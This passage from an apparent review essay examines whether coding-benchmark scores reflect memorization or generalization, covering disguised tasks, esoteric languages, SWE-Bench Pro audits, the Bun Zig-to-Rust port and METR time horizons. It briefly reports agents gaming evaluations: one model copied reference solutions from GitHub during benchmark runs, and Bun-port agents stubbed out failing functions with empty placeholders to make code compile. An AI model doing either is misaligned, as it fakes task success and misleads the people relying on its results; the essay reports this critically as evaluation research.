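Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself adds difficulty by applying it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would have left it with 14 or 15 solved tasks, and a difference that small could be lost in random variation. For example, if three tasks had changed from solved to unsolved and three from unsolved to solved in a single pair of runs, the 95% interval for the change in the number solved would extend almost five tasks in each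 direction.

The 19 solved tasks were also probably among the easiest, perhaps because the bug was easy to find whatever names the code used. If the disguise mainly hurts performance on tasks of medium difficulty, a model that already fails those tasks can't show the effect. Repeating the control with DeepSeek, which solves far more tasks, would have been more informative.

The effort figures are better evidence that familiarity matters, since they cover all 110 tasks. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 8% more actions and read 22% more tokens on the new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it took 76% more actions and read 255% more tokens. Chen and colleagues also saw larger increases in old and widely used projects, which models have probably seen most often. But those projects may also be larger, and good names help more in a large project.

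Names carry meaning as well as familiarity. If someone renamed the library's `late_fee(plan, days)` to `harbor_toll(season, crates)`, the code would still run correctly, but a programmer who had never seen the original would take longer to understand it. `LedgerSuite` is a similarly poor name for a set of database results. Renaming like this removes information that any newcomer would use, so some of the loss in performance would occur even in a model with no memory of the project. Replacing `QuerySet` with something equally descriptive, such as `ResultCollection`, would remove the familiar name but keep its meaning.

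Chen and colleagues don't report whether the disguise hurt performance more on tasks the model remembered. They could have tested this, because they had already rated how much each model recalled about each task.

Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, DeepSeek kept 92% of its original score and GPT-5.4-mini kept 76%. The remaining score can still reflect recall, because a model that has memorized the replacement of `$` with `\Z` in Django's username check can make the same change when the surrounding names are different.

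### Changing the solution to a short problem

In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed coding problems in ways that should make a model fail if it relies on stored answers. They started with 226 short Python problems from an extended version of MBPP and used GPT-4o to make three variants of each. The first scrambled some words and capital letters, and the second paraphrased the problem. For the third, GPT-4o altered the logic of the original solution and then changed the problem as little as possible to match, so the problem looks almost the same but the original solution is wrong.

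Their memorization score combines the loss in accuracy with a check on what the model wrote:

$$\mathrm{Mem} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{v} \left(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{v}\right) + \max\left(0,\; s_{\mathrm{old}} - s_{\mathrm{new}}\right)$$

The sum runs over the three variants $v$. The second part uses only answers to problems with altered logic and compares their structural similarity to the old solution, $s_{\mathrm{old}}$, with their similarity to the new one, $s_{\mathrm{new}}$. A model that keeps returning the old program scores high on this part.

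The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the original problems and solutions to see how known memorization affects the score. The last row of the table shows the result after 20 passes.

| Model | Original | Scrambled | Paraphrased | Altered logic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.7% | 32.7% | 42.5% | 42.0% | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5% | 41.6% | 46.9% | 38.5% | 0.041 |
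| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 47.3% | 62.8% | 44.2% | 0.100 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 82.3% | 73.9% | 81.4% | 42.9% | 0.428 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20.8 points on the original problems and by 18.6 points on paraphrases that the model had not trained on. Most of the benefit of memorizing a programming problem therefore carried over to the paraphrases, much as it did for mathematics questions in the *CleanScore* experiments. Accuracy didn't improve on problems with altered logic, and the average similarity of the model's answers to the old solutions rose from 0.16 to 0.50.

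Scrambling was a poor test of memorization. As the model memorized the original problems, the gap between original and scrambled problems shrank from 14 points to 8, so this part of the score moved in the wrong direction. Scrambling apparently does less harm when a model can recognize the problem and recall the answer than when it has to work the answer out from the question.

The fine-tuned model also provides a standard for judging the others. Before fine-tuning, every model scored zero on the structural part of the score, because their answers to problems with altered logic were more like the new solutions than the old ones. This is evidence against widespread recitation of the original answers.

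Qwen2.5-Coder's scores still look suspicious. The model beat Qwen2.5-7B by 15 to 16 points on the original and paraphrased problems, but by only about 6 points on the other two variants. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmark, which is plausible because Riddell and colleagues found many MBPP answers in public training data. But nobody measured whether the altered problems were harder, and rewriting an exercise can easily make it less natural.

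### Looking for a sudden drop

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied how performance falls as a task is changed more and more. They assume that recall fails suddenly while generalization weakens gradually. To illustrate this, they corrupted a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC article and asked GPT-4o to complete each. Its performance collapsed on the poem after a small amount of corruption but declined slowly on the article.

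They applied this idea to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. If the input was a written description, a language model produced paraphrases that were further and further from the original. If the input was code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. Each model answered every version three times. If $m_j$ is its average performance at step $j$, its sensitivity on that task is the largest drop from one step to the next:

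$$\mathrm{sensitivity} = \max_{j}\left(m_j - m_{j+1}\right)$$

For instance, averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 would give a sensitivity of 0.5. Djiré and colleagues treat high sensitivity as a sign of "memorization advantage", meaning better performance on inputs the model saw in training.

Two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data scored unexpectedly low. Defects4J, a set of 854 real bugs from Java projects, scored 0.2–0.4, compared with 0.5–0.8 for other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, which contains fixes for publicly listed security flaws, scored below 0.1, while other security benchmarks scored 0.4–0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalized from these data instead of memorizing them.

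The measure is too unreliable to support that conclusion. A model that fails the original task has no performance to lose, so it gets a low score too. Heavy memorization can also produce a low score, as the fine-tuned Qwen model showed when it kept most of its gain on paraphrases. Djiré and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a model could learn from many copies of an example to tolerate small changes to it, and that this may have happened with Defects4J and CVEFixes.

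High sensitivity scores are also hard to interpret. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be sensitive because it lacks the knowledge to handle the changed task. Chance can also raise the score, because the formula picks the largest of several drops. Averages of 0.7, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 give a sensitivity of 0.3, even though the last average equals the first.

Djiré and colleagues list two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContests, among StarCoder's training data, which allows a rough check of the measure. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS and far lower on the other code generation benchmarks, including CodeContests, so the measure detected only one of the two listed benchmarks.

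### Well-known algorithms in other languages and formats

In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) chose 77 algorithms so widely published that every model has almost certainly seen them, whereas most of these tests try to detect exposure. They tested whether models could write each algorithm in seven programming languages, for a total of 599 tasks. For network algorithms, such as finding the shortest route between two points, they also varied whether the program receives the network as a list of connections, a list of each point's neighbors, or a grid with a row and a column for every point.

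Fifteen models, most with 7 to 34 billion parameters, solved between 12.9% and 88.0% of the tasks. Maveli and colleagues report an average of 41.2%, but that matches the average for only the 13 models with open weights. All 15 scores in their table average 45.5%.

Pass rates fell by more than 10 points when the input to the same algorithm was a grid instead of a list of connections. A good programmer who remembered the algorithm would hardly be affected, because converting one format into the other takes only a few lines of code. The models had often stored a usable algorithm but could not reliably adapt it.

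Giving models a reference implementation from GitHub barely changed the average pass rate, which went from 41.2% to 40.9%. It helped a little on the 219 hardest tasks, where the pass rate rose from 12.9% to 16.9%. The true benefit may be larger, because the paper's appendix reports that the search found no suitable code for 168 of the 599 tasks. Still, not knowing the algorithm doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In one task, GPT-4o-mini found the critical connections in a network but failed because it didn't sort them.

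Maveli and colleagues describe correct answers as "retrieval", meaning that the model reconstructs a known algorithm without repeating stored text. To support this, they compared different models' answers to the same problems. No two answers were identical, and their average text similarity was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 80% of the pairs used the same approach.

Functional recall would produce this pattern, but so would generalization by models that had learned the same standard method from different sources. Maveli and colleagues concede that the two can't be told apart from outputs alone. They also compared the models' answers with one another, not with training code, so a model could still have copied a particular file despite the low similarity.

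### The same problems in languages few people use

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, made a much larger change of language. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithm exercises, and asked five models to solve them in esoteric languages, which people usually design as puzzles or jokes:

- **Brainfuck** has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
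- **Befunge-98** arranges code on a grid, where execution can move in several directions.
- **Whitespace** uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Shakespeare** programs read like the script of a play.
- **Unlambda** builds programs by applying functions to other functions.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt, and all the problems solved in those languages came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. The best result came from letting GPT-5.4 run its program, see the errors and try again, up to five times.

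Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data. GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra reject the explanation that the tasks are too hard, pointing out that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and improved on long-standing results.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that writing Brainfuck is easy. Brainfuck has no named variables, so the programmer must remember what each memory cell contains and which cell the program is on. One small edit can break all the code after it. The problems are the same in both languages, but solutions are much harder to write in Brainfuck.

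Scarcity also does not explain how the languages ranked. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace. Their Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which the study's interpreter rejected. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper causal test would need an artificial language and control over how much of it a model saw in training.

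Languages closer to Python seem to be easier for models to pick up. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) found that models could write some correct code in four other rare languages when given documentation and a few examples. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in one of these languages, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%, which they credit to its resemblance to Python. How well a model does therefore depends both on how rare the language is and on how much of what the model already knows carries over.

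### What happened when models could use tools

These low scores have since risen. The EsoLang-Bench website first reported that coding agents with access to interpreters did about twice as well as models without them. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages, and the strongest solved almost all the problems.

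Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could edit files, run programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next. It could submit three times per problem and saw only how many of the six hidden tests passed. The table compares GPT-5.4's best result under any prompting method in the original study with its result as an agent.

| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting only | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
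|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

Both studies used GPT-5.4 at the same high reasoning setting, so a difference in training can't explain the improvement. The model's earlier failures therefore occurred because it lacked practice in writing the language directly and the original test gave it little opportunity to make up for that, not because it was generally unable to solve problems in an unfamiliar language.

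The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming. In one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, which Brainfuck doesn't allow.

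Sharma and colleagues then banned generators to see how much they mattered. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved only 5 with prompting alone, so the other features of the agent setup, such as unlimited test runs, also helped a lot. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it wrote its generators in JavaScript (77 solved) or Rust (79 solved) instead of Python.

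This is generalization, since the agents used skills from familiar languages to produce programs in an unfamiliar one. It still depends on stored knowledge, including fluency in Python and possibly published tools that generate Brainfuck. The agents found a way to do most of the work in a language they already knew, so the result doesn't show that they became fluent in Brainfuck.

The weaker agents had the same tools but gained much less from them. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%. Written advice to build a generator barely helped. With a small library of Python helpers that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku solved only 7 with the library. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the strategy once they had the helpers, but they had not managed to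 build the helpers themselves.

On SWE-bench Verified, the six agents' scores are within 6.6 points of each other, while their averages on the esoteric languages differ by 88 points. This larger gap may reflect differences in the ability to build a code generator more than the weaker models' reliance on recall of SWE-bench projects such as Django. On two of the four languages, success depended heavily on a single technique, and a small library of helper functions was enough to bring Sonnet level with Opus on Brainfuck.

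A cleaner test would use a newly invented language with ordinary features, such as named variables, functions and readable errors, but its own keywords and library. Models could not have trained on it, and it would not be deliberately awkward to use. Testing the same agents on matched problems in Python and the new language, with equal time and tools, would show much more directly how far their skill carries over to code they haven't seen.

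## Performance on tasks whose answers were never published

Researchers can write new tasks and keep the solutions private, so that no model has trained on them. If they disguise an old task instead, they can't be sure they have disguised it enough.

### What a sealed solution rules out

Suppose a library wants retired readers to pay a late fee of 3. An engineer writes the request and makes the change without publishing the solution, so a model can't recall it. But if the library's software is public, the model may have already learned that `late_fee` calculates the fees, which file contains it and how the project's tests are written. This familiarity may help a lot, since most of the drop in scores on disguised projects came from renaming files, classes and functions.

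The model may also have stored similar code from elsewhere, such as the code another library uses to give retired readers a discount. So although it cannot recall an unpublished solution, it may still be familiar with the project or recall related logic.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal's freelance network. The engineers could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they had to keep their change unpublished. Agents worked offline and could not read the solution or the project's later history. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. They released 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

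The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution adds or removes 471 lines, compared with an average of 33 in SWE-bench.

Nearly all the tasks use public projects, and Vrdoljak and colleagues say the models' training data probably includes code from those projects. Some tasks also come from issues that had been open for a long time. People may have discussed solutions to these issues in public, so the training data could include useful ideas even though it does not include the final code.

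The grading gives partial credit. Each task has a set of weighted checks, typically about ten. Some checks are "blockers", and failing one caps the score. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing one gives a score of zero. If $c_i$ is the result of check $i$, from 0 to 1, $w_i$ is its weight and $\kappa$ is the task's cap, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if only a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

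For example, an agent that earns 0.85 on the checks but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 scores 0.60. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 |
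| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 |

Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues picked the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the average scores don't show how often these models would succeed on a typical unpublished task.

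Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and recall of a published solution can't explain any of these successes. Familiarity with the projects probably helped, and the solved tasks may be among the smaller ones. Even so, these successes are strong evidence that a current model can make substantial changes to real software by generalizing.

### The same models on DeepSWE

DeepSWE is a similar benchmark with 113 original tasks from 91 code repositories. Each task has its own handwritten tests, which give only a pass or a fail. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. That spread is equivalent to about one task.

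The same four models' scores span almost 35 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek scores about 39 points lower there than on DeepSWE, and that gap is larger if only full credit counts as a pass.

DeepSWE and the other benchmark both use original tasks whose solutions were not in the public record, so recall of published answers is a poor explanation for the gap between DeepSeek's scores. The gap could instead come from differences in the benchmarks' difficulty, grading and the tools they give to agents. DeepSeek may also have had more practice on tasks like DeepSWE's.

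### SWE-Bench Pro and the drop from 70% to 23%

People have nevertheless used lower scores on a newer benchmark to estimate how much of an older score came from recall. The best-known case is SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built to resist contamination. It has 1,865 tasks in three groups:

- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 projects with copyleft licenses.
- **Held out:** 858 tasks from 12 other copyleft projects, which Scale AI keeps private.
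- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups.

Deng and colleagues expected copyleft licenses to discourage companies from training on the public code in SWE-Bench Pro. The licenses are weak protection because the fixes for the public tasks are on the internet. OpenAI's probe for remembered answers also found some signs of recall on the benchmark. Only the commercial tasks come from code that was never public.

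When SWE-Bench Pro launched, most leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best scored only about 23% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) said the benchmark "measures true generalization over memorization". Clauday's later commentary, *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, concluded that "half the apparent skill was leakage" from Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro.

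That conclusion would follow only if the two benchmarks were equally difficult and graded equally well, but their difficulty differs. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro excludes such small fixes, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as the number of files increased.

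The launch scores also came from runs with a $2 spending limit per task. With the same 50-turn limit but no spending limit, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on the same public tasks.

| Model | $2 limit | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

The amount of detail in the task also affected scores. Human experts had added requirements and the names of any new functions the tests would call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score under the spending limit fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behavior. The model's memorized material was the same in every run, so recall can't account for these differences.

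The commercial tasks offer a better comparison. Scale AI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on public tasks and 17.8% on commercial ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. With 276 commercial tasks, Opus's drop could be due to chance, though GPT-5's probably isn't. Scale AI regards the commercial score as a more realistic measure of generalization. But startup code may be harder to work with, for example because it has less documentation, so even this gap can't be attributed to recall alone.

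### Faults in the new benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It retracted that recommendation in July. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the retraction. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the project and its tests then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers assessed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

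Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. Some tests required details that the description left out, and some descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

These figures allow a rough check of the claim that half of Opus 4.5's apparent skill was leakage. Leaving out the tasks with weak tests, about 23 to 25% of the benchmark had faults that could make a correct solution fail. If Opus could solve 80.9% of the fair tasks and none of these, its score would fall to about

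$$80.9\% \times (1 - 0.24) \approx 61\%$$

Faulty grading could therefore account for up to about 20 of the 35 points between its two scores, before allowing for any difference in difficulty. The true effect is probably smaller, because models pass some unfair tests and SWE-bench Verified also has unfair tests. Even so, the 35-point gap can't be used to measure recall, though recall may still have been important.

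Other problems pushed scores up. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agent review flagged as broken. Weak tests can explain at most about 30 of those passes. The model must have passed the other 26 or more by guessing well, remembering details or finding the answer during the test.

Some agents did find answers during the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are 16% of the public benchmark. Looking up answers is different from recalling them, but it would have inflated a score in the same way.

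### What happened after the repairs

Dan and colleagues revised the public part of the benchmark in October 2026. They ran AI audits of every task, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the final audits flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task description, a second engineer who had not seen the original or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

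| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or test environment could decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the description didn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| The tests were too weak | 1 | 33 |
| The description gave away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The description contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, about twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues counted every task that needed its own edit, including 223 where they changed only grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Many of those 223 may have been fair before the edit.

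On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. These models are much newer than those tested at the launch, so the repairs explain only part of the rise. Two examples isolate the effect of grading:

- **Tests that could not run:** The old grading software failed when an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed. This caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, to fail. None failed this way with the repaired software.
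- **A missing detail:** One task involved listing the apps installed on a Mac. When an app's name was unreadable, the tests expected `Sample`, but the description never said to remove the ending from `Sample.app`. Every model failed until the engineers added this detail, and then all five systems solved the task.

The second example also provides some evidence about recall. The reference solution removes `.app`, so a model that remembered it in full could have passed the original test, but none did. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired descriptions and found 18 that every configuration tested on the original versions had failed. On those 18 tasks, the models evidently didn't recall the missing details, or didn't use them. By contrast, GPT-5.2 apparently passed some unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified by remembering such details. However, the 18 tasks were selected because every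 configuration failed them, and models may have recalled the answers to others.

The near-perfect scores on the revised benchmark don't rule out recall either. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models, which may have memorized them in training.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Benchmark tasks are small next to some of the work that developers now give to models. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, its creator used Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how:

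1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide.
2. Agents tried the method on three files and then translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the new code from compiling.
4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six supported platforms. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions, and they make more than a million individual checks.

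Claude could not have recalled the Rust version of Bun, because it didn't exist until Claude wrote it. But the agents could read the original program, and Bun's design and algorithms came from those source files. Similarly, if someone asked Claude to translate `late_fee` into Rust, it could copy the numbers 5, 2, 7 and 12 from the Zig code without remembering or inventing the fee rule. Claude still had to know both languages and apply that knowledge consistently across a very large program. That is generalization, but it is evidence of skill at translation and debugging, not of an ability to design a program like Bun.

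The known mistakes fit this account. Sumner lists 19 regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), mostly from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude translated Zig's `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`. Zig runs the code inside `assert` in every build, but Rust leaves out `debug_assert!` in release builds. The code inside this one updated a list of files, so the released program stopped updating the list.

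The tests also gave the agents far more feedback than most benchmarks do, and Sumner supervised the agents closely. When told to make the code compile, for example, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders until Sumner changed the instructions.

The 11 days cover the work until Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) notes that Anthropic employees and AI agents were still working on it in late July, with no stable release. Lockwood suggests that the total cost could be approaching $800,000, assuming spending of $10,000 a day. Sumner's figure for the work before the merge was $165,000. The Rust version became a stable release on August 20, according to Bun's release announcement (2026).

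Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and chose a project with unusually thorough tests, so the port doesn't show how often similar efforts succeed. ExpertCrowd-SWE covers much smaller changes but tests more of the design work that the port left out, because an agent gets only a short request and must decide how the new code should work.

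## What the balance implies for judging competence and forecasting capabilities

Current models' successes on unpublished tasks show that they can do substantial programming work by generalization. But most published scores come from public projects, where recall also contributes. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. An employer wants to know how well a model will do a particular job, while a forecaster wants to know how fast models are improving.

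### Whether recall counts as competence

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it argued that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and no longer reflected better software development in practice. The company compares this contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

The opposing case starts from how people work. A programmer who has spent years on Django will fix a Django bug faster than an equally skilled newcomer, and employers value that advantage. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites a comparison on the codebase of METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Maintainers resolved issues 5 to 18 times faster than professionals who were new to the code.

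Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of memory.

| What the model remembers | Helps on the benchmark task | Helps on a new bug in the same project | Helps in a private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix for one bug | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| A project's layout, names and conventions | Yes | Yes | Only if the private code builds on that project |
| The language and its common libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

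Remembering a particular fix is the clearest case of an inflated score, since nobody needs that bug fixed again. Knowing Python is competence almost anywhere Python is used. Familiarity with a project falls in between. Knowledge of Django's internals is a real skill for a team that maintains Django, but it is much less useful to a bank with its own payment software.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high. Nearly half of its tasks come from Django, and more than 80% come from five projects. Most software engineers work on closed-source code that models won't know, so Brand and Denain doubt that the scores carry over to software engineering in general. However, they don't object to bug reports that suggest a fix, because real bug reports often do. By the same reasoning,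 familiarity with a public project is a fair advantage when the job is to work on that project.

### How much models lose on private code

The most direct evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where two models' success rates were about a fifth and a third lower on startup code than on public code. When the projects in SWE-bench Verified were disguised, three other models solved 8% to 24% fewer tasks.

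These losses are large enough to affect the decision to use a model, but they are far from a collapse. They may partly reflect harder tasks, and they could be quite different for today's leading models.

A company can better estimate a model's competence by having it fix bugs that the company's own engineers have already fixed. If the code has stayed private, the model can't have memorized the fixes. The company would have to hide the later project history from the model and check that its tests accept any correct solution.

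### A score as a mixture

A benchmark score combines a model's results on tasks it has seen with its results on tasks it hasn't:

$$\text{score} = c \, s_{\mathrm{seen}} + (1 - c)\, s_{\mathrm{unseen}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of tasks whose answers were in the training data, and the two $s$ terms are the success rates on seen and unseen tasks. Suppose the training data contained the answers to 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If a model solves 90% of the seen tasks (54) and 60% of the unseen ones (24), it scores 78%. On private tasks as hard as the unseen ones, $c$ is zero, so the model should score about 60%.

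The trouble is that a leaderboard reports only the 78%, and many combinations produce it.

| Share seen | Success on seen tasks | Success on unseen tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 73% | 78% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 83% | 33% | 78% |

A company with private code could expect a 73% success rate in the first case and 33% in the last. To tell these cases apart, someone has to sort the tasks into seen and unseen. Singh and colleagues then measure the effect of contamination as the "estimated performance gain", the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean tasks. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

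$$\text{score} - s_{\mathrm{unseen}} = c\,(s_{\mathrm{seen}} - s_{\mathrm{unseen}})$$

which is 18 points in the example with 60 seen tasks.

The sorting depends on what counts as seen. Singh and colleagues describe several rules that developers have used. One rule flagged a task if any run of 8 to 13 tokens appeared in the training data, another required more than 70% of its short sequences to appear, and a third checked three random strings of 50 characters. These rules can give different values of $c$ for the same model and benchmark.

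An error in $c$ also affects the success rates. Suppose the search finds only 30 of the 60 seen tasks. The supposedly clean group then contains 30 seen tasks, of which the model solves 27, and 40 unseen tasks, of which it solves 24. It solves 51 of these 70 tasks, or 73%, so the estimated gain is 5 points instead of 18.

Flagging too many tasks does less damage than flagging too few, because it makes the estimate noisier but doesn't make contamination look harmless. If the search finds all 60 seen tasks but also flags 20 unseen ones, the clean group shrinks to 20 tasks. The model still solves about 60% of those, provided the wrongly flagged tasks are of typical difficulty, so the estimated gain remains 18 points.

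That fits what Singh and colleagues found when they compared search methods on 13 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, using the older Llama 1 and Pythia models. Methods that required long matches, or more than one copy in the training data, missed contaminated tasks that affected scores. They conclude that several developers had underestimated the effect of contamination for this reason. They prefer the methods that reveal the largest gains, but a method that happens to flag easy tasks will also appear to reveal a large gain.

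Even after a perfect search, the seen tasks may be easier or harder than the unseen ones, so the estimated gain may not be due to recall alone.

### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters care more about how scores change than about any single score. The best-known measure for software is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

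METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, using estimates where it lacks reliable times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

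$$\log \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p(t)$ to one half gives a time horizon of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Recall could be one reason it always succeeded on some tasks, but so could differences in difficulty that human time doesn't capture.

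METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### What a constant error does to a forecast

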